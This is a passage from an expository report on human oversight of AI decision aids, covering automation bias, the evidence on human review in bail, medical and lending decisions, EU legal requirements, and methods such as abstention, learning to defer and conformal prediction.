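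The framework also distinguishes relying on the model too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer follows the model in a random half of the disagreements and gets 825 answers right instead of 875. Someone who followed it equally often but in the best cases would get about 871. Only about 4 of the 50 lost answers come from following the model too often, and the other 46 from following it in the wrong cases. Teaching this officer to use the model's stated confidence could recover most of the loss, whereas telling them to trust the model less would recover very little.

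Guo and colleagues compare the officer's result with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Here that is the model, with 850, so this officer's involvement makes the decisions worse by that standard.

### When the problem is not well defined

These measures assume that a recommendation is either right or wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibrated trust suits only "small-world" problems, in which people know their aims, their options and the possible outcomes. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown. These problems involve more than the unknown probabilities discussed in the case for precaution, because even the maximin rule needs a list of possible outcomes.

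Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct, so the usual measures would count following it as appropriate reliance. But asking only whether the hiker should trust the tool leaves out the hiker's decisions about what mattered most and whether to take either path at all, rather than wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

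Benk and Sokol also warn that using AI can change people's goals, and therefore the standard for judging its advice. They think Guo and colleagues' framework works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

A defender of calibrated trust can reply that the hiker's tool failed the conditions for reliance. It compared only distances, so its recommendation did not account for the hiker's need to stay safe in a storm. Nothing in the example indicates that anyone had tested whether its recommendations prevented injuries. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the hiker had grounds to trust the tool only to identify the shorter path. The alternatives need the same scrutiny, because waiting could be dangerous and an experienced hiker could be wrong.

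This reply works only if the hiker realises that shelter matters, because otherwise they will see no mismatch between the recommendation and the decision. Many important decisions have this problem. When a court decides whether to take a child into care, for example, people may disagree about what a good outcome would be, and some considerations may emerge only at the hearing. A test record could show that a model accurately predicts something relevant, such as whether the child will be injured again, but not that it makes the whole decision well. The court could then rely on the model for that prediction alone.

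Benk and Sokol want AI to help people with the rest of such a decision by working out their aims, options and ways of deciding. They admit that such help is hard to evaluate, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, even if the reasoning was sound. Their objection is weaker for New York's bail decisions, where only one outcome counted, than for sentencing.

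### The same conditions for human advisers

Lee and See's definition of trust covers people as well as machines, and the conditions for reliance can too. An officer who rejects a model's recommendation has to rely on their own judgement or a colleague's. That colleague may never have checked their predictions against outcomes, and may have met few similar applicants. They may also be overconfident, like the friends of O'Neill's who overestimate their own competence, and their incentives can affect their advice, as hopes of playoff work may have affected NBA referees.

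Human advisers have the advantage that people can question their reasons, ask them to consider a new fact, and hold them responsible for bad advice. But responsibility is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The prospect of blame makes a doctor's diagnosis more reliable only if it makes the doctor more careful or better informed.

Relying on a second human opinion also requires evidence that it helps. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. In all ten datasets, this would have produced more correct decisions than giving one person AI advice. But the second person sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, because people and AI tended to make the same mistakes. On average, following the AI in every disagreement would have settled about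 as many correctly as the second person did.

Weak evidence for human judgement does not count in a model's favour. A hospital that has never recorded how often its doctors are wrong has no evidence that an untested model would do better. Few advisers have a record long enough to test, so people often rely on qualifications instead. Lee and See note that we trust engineers we have never met because of the education and regulation behind their profession. This is reasonable if the qualifications are hard to obtain without the relevant skill. Relying on a model would be reasonable for the same reason if it had passed an equally demanding independent test on cases like those it would be used for.

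## Whether human review improves machine decisions

Each of the approaches described so far uses a human reviewer. A precautionary hospital has a doctor check the model's diagnosis, a lender that practises humble trust hears appeals, and the right to be an exception requires someone to ask whether the rule fits the case. These approaches and European law all rest on the assumption that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes without overturning too many of its correct decisions.

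### What the law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

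A bank could try to escape the rule by having an officer sign off every recommendation without reading it, since the decision would then not be "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have closed this gap with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

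Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

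These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the duties that will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the date as 2 August 2028.

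In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that the policies rely on abilities reviewers lack, because people are poor at judging the quality of a recommendation and often override the wrong ones. Requiring oversight can then do harm by letting officials feel justified in adopting a flawed system and leaving a front-line worker to take the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the system is suitable and that its staff can oversee it, and to submit this evidence to public review. His proposal resembles the Wingspread burden of proof, except that the agency must produce evidence about the reviewer as well as the machine.

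### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Psychologists have found people both too reluctant and too willing to follow algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments. In some, participants predicted the success of MBA students from their applications. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Beforehand, they were shown how the model had performed, how the person had performed, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

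Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. Everybody got the same advice, but those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. At those rates, someone who guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would move to 152 in the first group and 149 in the second.

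The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In another of Logg's experiments, professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Automation bias can be much stronger than this mild preference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

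Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to half the doctors, who did significantly worse than the rest.

Both experiments used far more bad advice than a good system would give. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 individual case readings with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of these readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. That is only 0.2% of all the readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The overall figure is low more because the model was accurate than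 because the pathologists were vigilant, so a hospital could not expect the same figure from a worse model.

### People and AI together

Studies of over-reliance and under-reliance do not show whether the final decisions improve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, expressing differences in performance in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better.

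The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI judged better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

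A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, human review works worst on the tasks where AI is strongest, and such tasks will become more common as AI improves.

The comparison sets a somewhat high bar for the combinations. A deployer may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better, and picking the winner from measured results makes it look slightly better than it is. Still, the pattern also appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons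 included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on the shortfall than on the gain. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes their experiment on how people respond when they can change an algorithm's output. In 2021 they asked 292 students at a Swiss university to predict other people's maths test scores from short profiles. The students could use estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that both were equally accurate. The share who chose the model was 66% when they could not change the estimate and 7 percentage points higher when they could.

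The students reduced accuracy when they changed the model's estimates. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they adjusted them by less. Review meant to stop serious errors should do the opposite. But the students had only a short profile, so they had little means of recognising a large error. The results therefore apply more to reviewers who repeat the model's task with the same facts than to a loan officer who has interviewed the applicant.

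### A judge with and without a score

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment, described earlier, also tested whether the tool improved the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions in a randomly chosen half of cases, where the judge saw the tool's recommendation, with those in the other half.

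Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem, because both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Suppose this share is 75 in every 100. If the judge releases 60 of those 75 without the tool and 63 with it, then 15 get cash bail needlessly without the tool and 12 with it. The difference would still be 3 if the share were 70 or 80, so the researchers don't need to know the share, and they can count mistaken releases directly.

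The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75% after seeing it. The tool slightly changed who got cash bail, but the overall use of cash bail stayed at about 25%. The tool made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, and the judge's decisions to overrule it were not clearly correct.

The tool never decided a case, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the judge compared with the tool acting alone. Even this range showed that the tool was needlessly harsh. Human review therefore protected defendants from the tool, although the tool did little to help the judge.

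Whether the judge was better than the tool overall depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a new crime by someone released on a signature. In the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025, the data clearly favoured the judge if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as the crime. Below that ratio the result was unclear, and the data did not favour the tool at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1. A precautionary court, which counts the crime as worse, therefore gets no clear answer. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, made worse decisions than the judge.

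These are interim results from one county, and the tool is a simple points system. But they are consistent with the wider evidence from criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic aids have had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions.

### Doctors with language models

In medicine, the machine is now often better than the doctor it assists. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

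Later trials have found larger benefits for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but slowed the doctors down. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts in the paper imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

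| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

As reviewers, the doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers and rejected 67 of its 644 right ones. Under-reliance and over-reliance were about equally common. When CORA was right and the doctor had started with a wrong answer, the doctor still ended with a wrong answer 36% of the time. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor gave it up 35% of the time.

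CORA's sources were supposed to help doctors check its answers. When CORA gave a wrong answer, doctors who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The doctors could not examine a patient, so, like Sele and Chugunova's students, they had few facts that the machine lacked.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most trials of such systems have used written cases. Doctors may behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which only some doctors had a chatbot's assessment. The researchers could not tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot, but also that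 it did not noticeably change their diagnoses or treatment plans.

### Loss of skill

Hour-long experiments cannot show how years of working with a machine affect the reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. Doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in about 22% afterwards.

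Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told *Fortune* that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could also have contributed.

If the loss of skill is real, patients are worse off whenever the system is unavailable. When it is available, they may still be better off than before, provided it finds more growths than unaided doctors used to. But a doctor who has become worse at seeing growths is also less likely to notice one the system has missed. A hospital that justified the system by citing the doctor's supervision would be relying on a safeguard that the system was weakening.

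### Recommendations that are costly to reject

A skilled reviewer may still follow bad advice to protect themselves. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime can expect much less trouble if a tool recommended the release than if it recommended against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this by treating the recommendation as a default. The decision maker learns something from it but also suffers personally after going against it and being wrong.

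In the loan example, C is the cost of a default and D the cost of losing a good customer. Suppose the model recommends refusal, and an officer who lends anyway will bear an extra personal cost B if the borrower defaults. The officer will then lend only if the chance of repayment is above

(C + B) / (C + B + D).

If the bank regards both mistakes as equally bad, with C and D both 1, it wants a threshold of 50%. If B is 9, the officer uses 10/11, or about 91%. The officer then decides as if defaults were ten times as bad as lost customers, which no one at the bank believes.

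This can make advice worse than no advice. Suppose half the applicants would repay, and the officer's judgement is as informative as the score in the first loan example. The model uses separate, weaker evidence and on its own would misjudge 31% of each group. The table gives results per 1,000 applicants.

| | Officer alone | With advice, no blame | With advice and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment required after advice to refuse | – | 50% | 91% |
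| Repayers refused | 79 | 70 | 137 |
| Defaulters accepted | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 140 | 182 |

The advice prevents 19 mistakes when the officer faces no blame, but with blame the officer makes 23 more mistakes than with no advice, because fear of blame outweighs the officer's own better evidence.

Blame will usually make officers more cautious about applicants, however accurate the model is, because wrongful refusals go unseen. If the bank has already set a strict threshold to allow for the cost of defaults, the officer's self-protection adds further caution that the bank did not choose. In principle, blame could also lower the officer's threshold, if officers were blamed for refusing applicants whom the model recommended.

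McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. The effect must vary from court to court, since the Dane County judge still disagreed with the tool in a quarter of cases after seeing its recommendation. A deployer could make disagreement less risky for officers by protecting those who record a good reason for overruling the model. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest recommending the cautious option less often, or giving no recommendation when the model's prediction is uncertain.

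### When review helps

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. The Houston magistrates who noticed errors in a defendant's record had such information, as does a loan officer who hears that an applicant missed payments while in hospital. A deployer can use this advantage by asking reviewers to check the facts and listen to the person being judged, instead of predicting the outcome again. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they stress that this is only a correlation. Their 2024 analysis included just three experiments with a fixed division of work.

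Reviewers also need time. A bank that gives its officers two minutes per file cannot expect them to find a hospital stay. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones. Time pressure did not make them adopt the AI's mistakes more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

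Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on their decisions. When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answer was right.

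None of these studies varied the feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Ahn and colleagues tested feedback directly and found only the modest improvement mentioned earlier. Lenders and courts would find it hard to achieve even that, because a default may take years to appear and refusals bring no feedback.

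## Decision procedures that allow for the model's limits

Few organisations can give every case to a reviewer with the time and extra facts to improve on the model. A bank that can't do this can allow for the model's mistakes in other ways. It can send only the doubtful applications to a loan officer, ask for more facts before refusing anyone, lend to a few applicants the model would reject, or show the officer how uncertain the model's answer is.

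### Referring doubtful cases

Engineers say that a model abstains when it leaves a case undecided. They also call this a reject option, meaning that the model rejects its own prediction, not the applicant. The standard method, Chow's rule, compares the expected loss from each decision with the loss from making none. It comes from a 1970 paper that *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) counts among the early studies of the subject.

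In the loan example, a default costs 10 units and a lost good customer costs 1. Suppose the bank can also refer an application, for 0.5 units, to a loan officer who always reaches the right answer. If p is the applicant's chance of repaying, the expected cost is 10(1 − p) for accepting and p for refusing. Accepting is cheaper than referring when 10(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p > 95%. Refusing is cheaper than referring when p < 50%. The bank should therefore accept applicants above 95%, refuse those below 50%, and refer everyone in between.

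Without review, the bank had a single threshold of 91%. The new band extends much further below that threshold than above it, because the expected cost of accepting changes ten times as fast as the expected cost of refusing. At 91%, accepting and refusing each have an expected cost of about 0.91 units. The better decision never has a higher expected cost than this, so a bank should never pay more than that for a review.

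The lower limit depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it also counts the 4 units an applicant loses when wrongly refused, D rises to 5, and the bank should refuse without review only applicants whose chance of repaying is below 10%. An applicant with a 20% chance would then get a review.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of each limit a case falls on, so the bank doesn't need an exact probability for each person. An applicant at 96% and one at 99% both get the loan, so it does no harm if the model confuses the two probabilities.

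### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real loan officers are sometimes wrong. If an officer misjudges 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and the officer's verdict is final, referring an applicant costs

0.5 + 0.1 × [10(1 − p) + p].

The bank should now refer only applicants whose chance of repaying is between 79% and 93%. The table compares the results per 1,000 applicants in the first loan example, where half would repay.

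| | No review | Officer never wrong | Officer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying that leads to review | – | 50% to 95% | 79% to 93% |
| Applicants reviewed | 0 | 337 | 149 |
| Repayers refused | 280 | 79 | 197 |
| Defaulters accepted | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Total cost | 359 | 282 | 341 |

A perfect officer would save the bank 77 units and spare 201 good applicants a refusal, but an officer who is right 90% of the time saves only 18 units. With the less accurate officer, the bank refers fewer applicants for review. Most of those it stops referring are the least likely to repay, because an officer who sees many likely defaulters will approve some of them by mistake, costing the bank 10 units each. Once the officer is wrong more than about 22% of the time, the bank does best to refer nobody.

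These figures are based on the assumption that the officer is equally good at every file. A method called learning to defer drops that assumption by training the model and the referral rule together, on past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that, if all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. The system gives a score to each possible answer and another to deferring. Training raises the score for the true answer and, in cases the expert got right, the score for deferring.

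The results can differ from Chow's rule. A system may hand over a scan despite 90% confidence in its own answer, because the radiologist is right about such scans 95% of the time, and it may keep a scan at 60% confidence because the radiologist is right about those less than 60% of the time.

A referral rule learned from an expert's past record can go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple photographs fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed the attention checks.

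Their own system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and refers fewer cases when it is low. It beat ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, including chest X-rays, but the experts were simulated, with accuracy set by the researchers. In use, the system could learn whether the expert was right only from cases that it had referred and that somebody had later verified. A hospital can get some of those answers from biopsies within days, but a bank has to wait to see whether borrowers default.

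Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which the cost of referring a case to an expert depends on how many are already waiting. If a backlog raises the cost of a perfect review from 0.5 to 0.8 units, the bank in the example should refer only applicants whose chance of repaying is between 80% and 92%. An applicant with a 60% chance would then be reviewed in a quiet week but refused in a busy one. That may be efficient, but it would be hard to justify to the applicant.

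### Whether the model's confidence reveals its mistakes

Chow's rule sends the right cases to a person only if the model's probabilities are roughly correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when those probabilities are far off. If a model estimates a 97% chance that an applicant will repay and the true chance is 90%, the bank approves the loan at an expected cost of 1 unit, although a perfect review would have cost 0.5. If the model estimates 90% and the true chance is 97%, the bank pays 0.5 for a review when approving the loan would have had an expected cost of 0.3.

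Knowles and colleagues therefore say that a reject option should be used only if the model is well calibrated, and they note that modern neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Language models can also be badly calibrated, as Laya was in the tests described earlier.

A model's confidence is itself a prediction, usually learned from the same data as the prediction it rates, so gaps in that data can make both wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a model should abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the training data contains plenty of similar cases, but the model can't separate them. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguity and can miss novel cases. For example, a model trained on salaried borrowers might be 97% confident in its prediction about a self-employed immigrant simply because nothing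 in its data contradicts that figure.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways to build the reject option:

- A separate filter compares each new case with the training data and holds back the strange ones. A deployer can add it to any existing model, but it won't notice familiar cases that the model gets wrong.
- A rule that uses the model's own output, as Chow's does, can catch those cases, provided the confidence measure is good.
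- Engineers can train the prediction and the abstention as a single system, which may work better but can require a new learning method.

A lender could combine a filter for unfamiliar applicants with Chow's rule for the rest.

A deployer can find out with little effort whether abstention is likely to help. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 past cases, and the deployer sets aside the 200 in which it was least confident. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, the error rate in the remaining cases falls from 10% to 5%. If they contain only 20, the rate stays at 10%, and the deployer would be paying to review 200 cases that it might as well have picked at random. The test needs cases with known outcomes, so it can't show how a lending model behaves with people the bank has always refused.

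### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction lets a model give several answers when it is unsure. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
2. Collect past cases that played no part in training, and note what probability the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred.
3. Find the cut-off that this probability reached in about 90% of the cases.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose probability is above the cut-off.

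With 99 past borrowers, for example, the bank ranks the probabilities that the model gave to the true outcomes from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If this is 30%, a new applicant gets every answer to which the model gives at least 30%. An applicant with an 88% probability of repaying gets only "will repay", one with 20% gets only "will default", and one with 60% gets both, so the bank refers the case.

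The list will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new applicants come from the same population as past ones. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists. But the guarantee doesn't account for some mistakes costing more than others. An applicant with an estimated 75% chance of repaying also gets the single answer "will repay", but the bank should not lend to them without review if a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer. Chow's rule is a better guide for choosing between two options when the possible mistakes have unequal costs.

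Sets are more informative when there are many possible answers, as in medical diagnosis. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested them on classifying cancers. When the model's top answer was wrong, the set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the three answers in the set differed over the status of a protein called HER2, so doctors knew to test for it before choosing a treatment. The 79.7% is not enough to show that the sets are useful, because a useful set must also be short, and one that listed every possible cancer would score 100%.

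People do seem to benefit from the varying length. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which people identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, and types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal sets. The researchers set up both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than those who always saw three answers. The conformal sets for the photographs averaged 1.7 answers, so people had fewer wrong options to consider when the model was sure. The sets did not always make people faster.

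These participants could choose an answer outside the set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites research on the harm that can result when people may choose only from the set. A doctor who recognises a disease that the model has left out would then have to give an answer they know is wrong.

Hospitals may also misunderstand the guarantee. It holds for any number of past cases, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. The promised 90% is an average over all the samples a hospital might have drawn, so a hospital with a small sample can end up well below it. If many hospitals each used 19 past cases, about one in twelve would get sets that contained the right diagnosis less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 cases each,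 hardly any would fall below 87%.

### Asking for more before refusing

Another way to deal with a doubtful case is to collect more facts about the person until the model is confident enough to decide, as Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) propose in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*. They take the idea from criminal trials, where the prosecution has to supply the evidence and the defendant may remain silent. They say the "burden of uncertainty" should fall on the decision maker.

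Bakker and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who finds some candidates harder to judge because their schools and employers are unfamiliar. They would have the manager spend longer on these candidates, so that each decision is equally likely to be right. Giving everybody the same short interview would leave the manager more likely to misjudge the unfamiliar candidates.

Their procedure starts with a few facts and estimates the probability h that the person belongs in the positive class, such as those who will repay. If h falls between a lower and an upper limit, the system picks the next fact by weighing its expected usefulness against its cost, and then estimates h again. It stops when h reaches either limit. The measure of error is the expected gap between the stated probability and what happens, which is 2h(1 − h) for a calibrated model. To hold everyone to the same error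 β, the limits must be

½ + ½√(1 − 2β) and ½ − ½√(1 − 2β).

If β is 0.095, the limits are 95% and 5%. Suppose the bank first gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. If a clean rent record is three times as common among repayers as among defaulters, it raises the figure to 82%. A good reference from an employer, five times as common among repayers and independent of the rent record, then raises it to 96%, and the applicant gets the loan.

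The upper limit matches the one from Chow's rule, but the lower limit protects applicants far more. Chow's rule let the bank refuse anyone below 50%, because the bank loses little by turning away a good customer. Under Bakker and colleagues' procedure, the bank would have to keep collecting facts and could refuse an applicant only once the chance fell to 5%. A bank that counted only its own losses would rarely do this, so the procedure depends on a moral or legal reason for treating applicants equally.

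Equal treatment can take more information. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that requiring a given confidence in every case never takes less information than reaching it on average. For example, a bank might reach 97% confidence on 90 applicants after one document each, but only 80% on another 10, who each need twelve documents in total to reach 95%. The bank could average 95% with 100 documents, but would need 210 to reach at least 95% for every applicant. The extra 110 documents all concern the 10 applicants who would otherwise have faced the highest risk of error.

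Bakker and colleagues tested the procedure on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, using it to predict whether each household was poor. The model was less accurate for rural households, and the procedure collected more facts about them without using any group labels. For the same overall accuracy, errors were more evenly spread than when every household supplied the same number of facts.

The procedure did worse when the researchers demanded high confidence, because it ran out of useful questions. Even with all the survey's facts, the model was right only 76% of the time. Bakker and colleagues advise a decision maker in this position to accept a less ambitious target, or to make no final decision and look for better questions. Their method extends the one in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), which also stops collecting facts about someone when its confidence is no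 longer improving much.

Equal error rates don't guarantee that good applicants in every group do equally well. If 90% of one group and 60% of another would repay, holding everyone to the same limit on expected error will still produce different rates of wrongful refusal. Equalising those rates would require different limits for each group, which Bakker and colleagues admit could seem unfair.

The people who are hardest to judge also have to reveal the most about themselves. Bakker and colleagues worry that this will add to the surveillance of minorities, whom the police often watch too closely already. But the procedure stops collecting information once it has enough, so most people would reveal less than they do to a bank that requires every form to be filled in. The burden is also lighter if applicants choose what to offer. Knowles and colleagues mention lenders in East Africa that use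 mobile phone records to assess people without bank accounts, which helps applicants who would otherwise have no record.

Inviting people to supply more facts achieves nothing if nobody uses them. Credit agencies let people add a "Notice of Correction" of up to 200 words to their file, which someone like GH could use to explain her missed payments. Knowles and colleagues know of no system that processes these notices automatically, and they say a notice can draw more attention to the bad mark.

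### Lending to people the model would refuse

Paperwork cannot show how refused applicants would have behaved. Kilbertus and colleagues, whose work Wei discusses in the paper described below, found that an organisation that always follows a fixed threshold may never collect the data it needs to find a better one, but that it can collect this data if it makes some decisions at random.

Knowles and colleagues suggest widening the threshold into a band and deciding cases within it by lottery. In the strict version of the loan example, about 105 of every 1,000 applicants have a repayment probability between 80% and the threshold of 91%. If the bank lends to a random tenth of them, it makes about 10 or 11 extra loans, of which 9 should be repaid. The experiment adds about 6 units to a total cost of 359. After 10,000 applicants, the bank would have about 105 results. If 95% of these borrowers repaid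 instead of the expected 86%, the bank would have good evidence that its threshold was too strict.

The cost rises steeply as scores fall. Lending to someone with an 85% chance of repaying costs the bank about 0.65 units more than refusing, and lending to someone with a 30% chance costs 6.7. The bank can therefore afford to experiment near the threshold, but it would learn nothing about people with very low scores, including some of those the model has misjudged most badly.

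Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long such an experiment should last for a group of people whom the bank can't tell apart and whose repayment rate it doesn't know. Suppose the bank thinks the rate is equally likely to be 98% or 80%. The average is 89%, just under the threshold, so a bank that considered only the next applicant would refuse the whole group forever.

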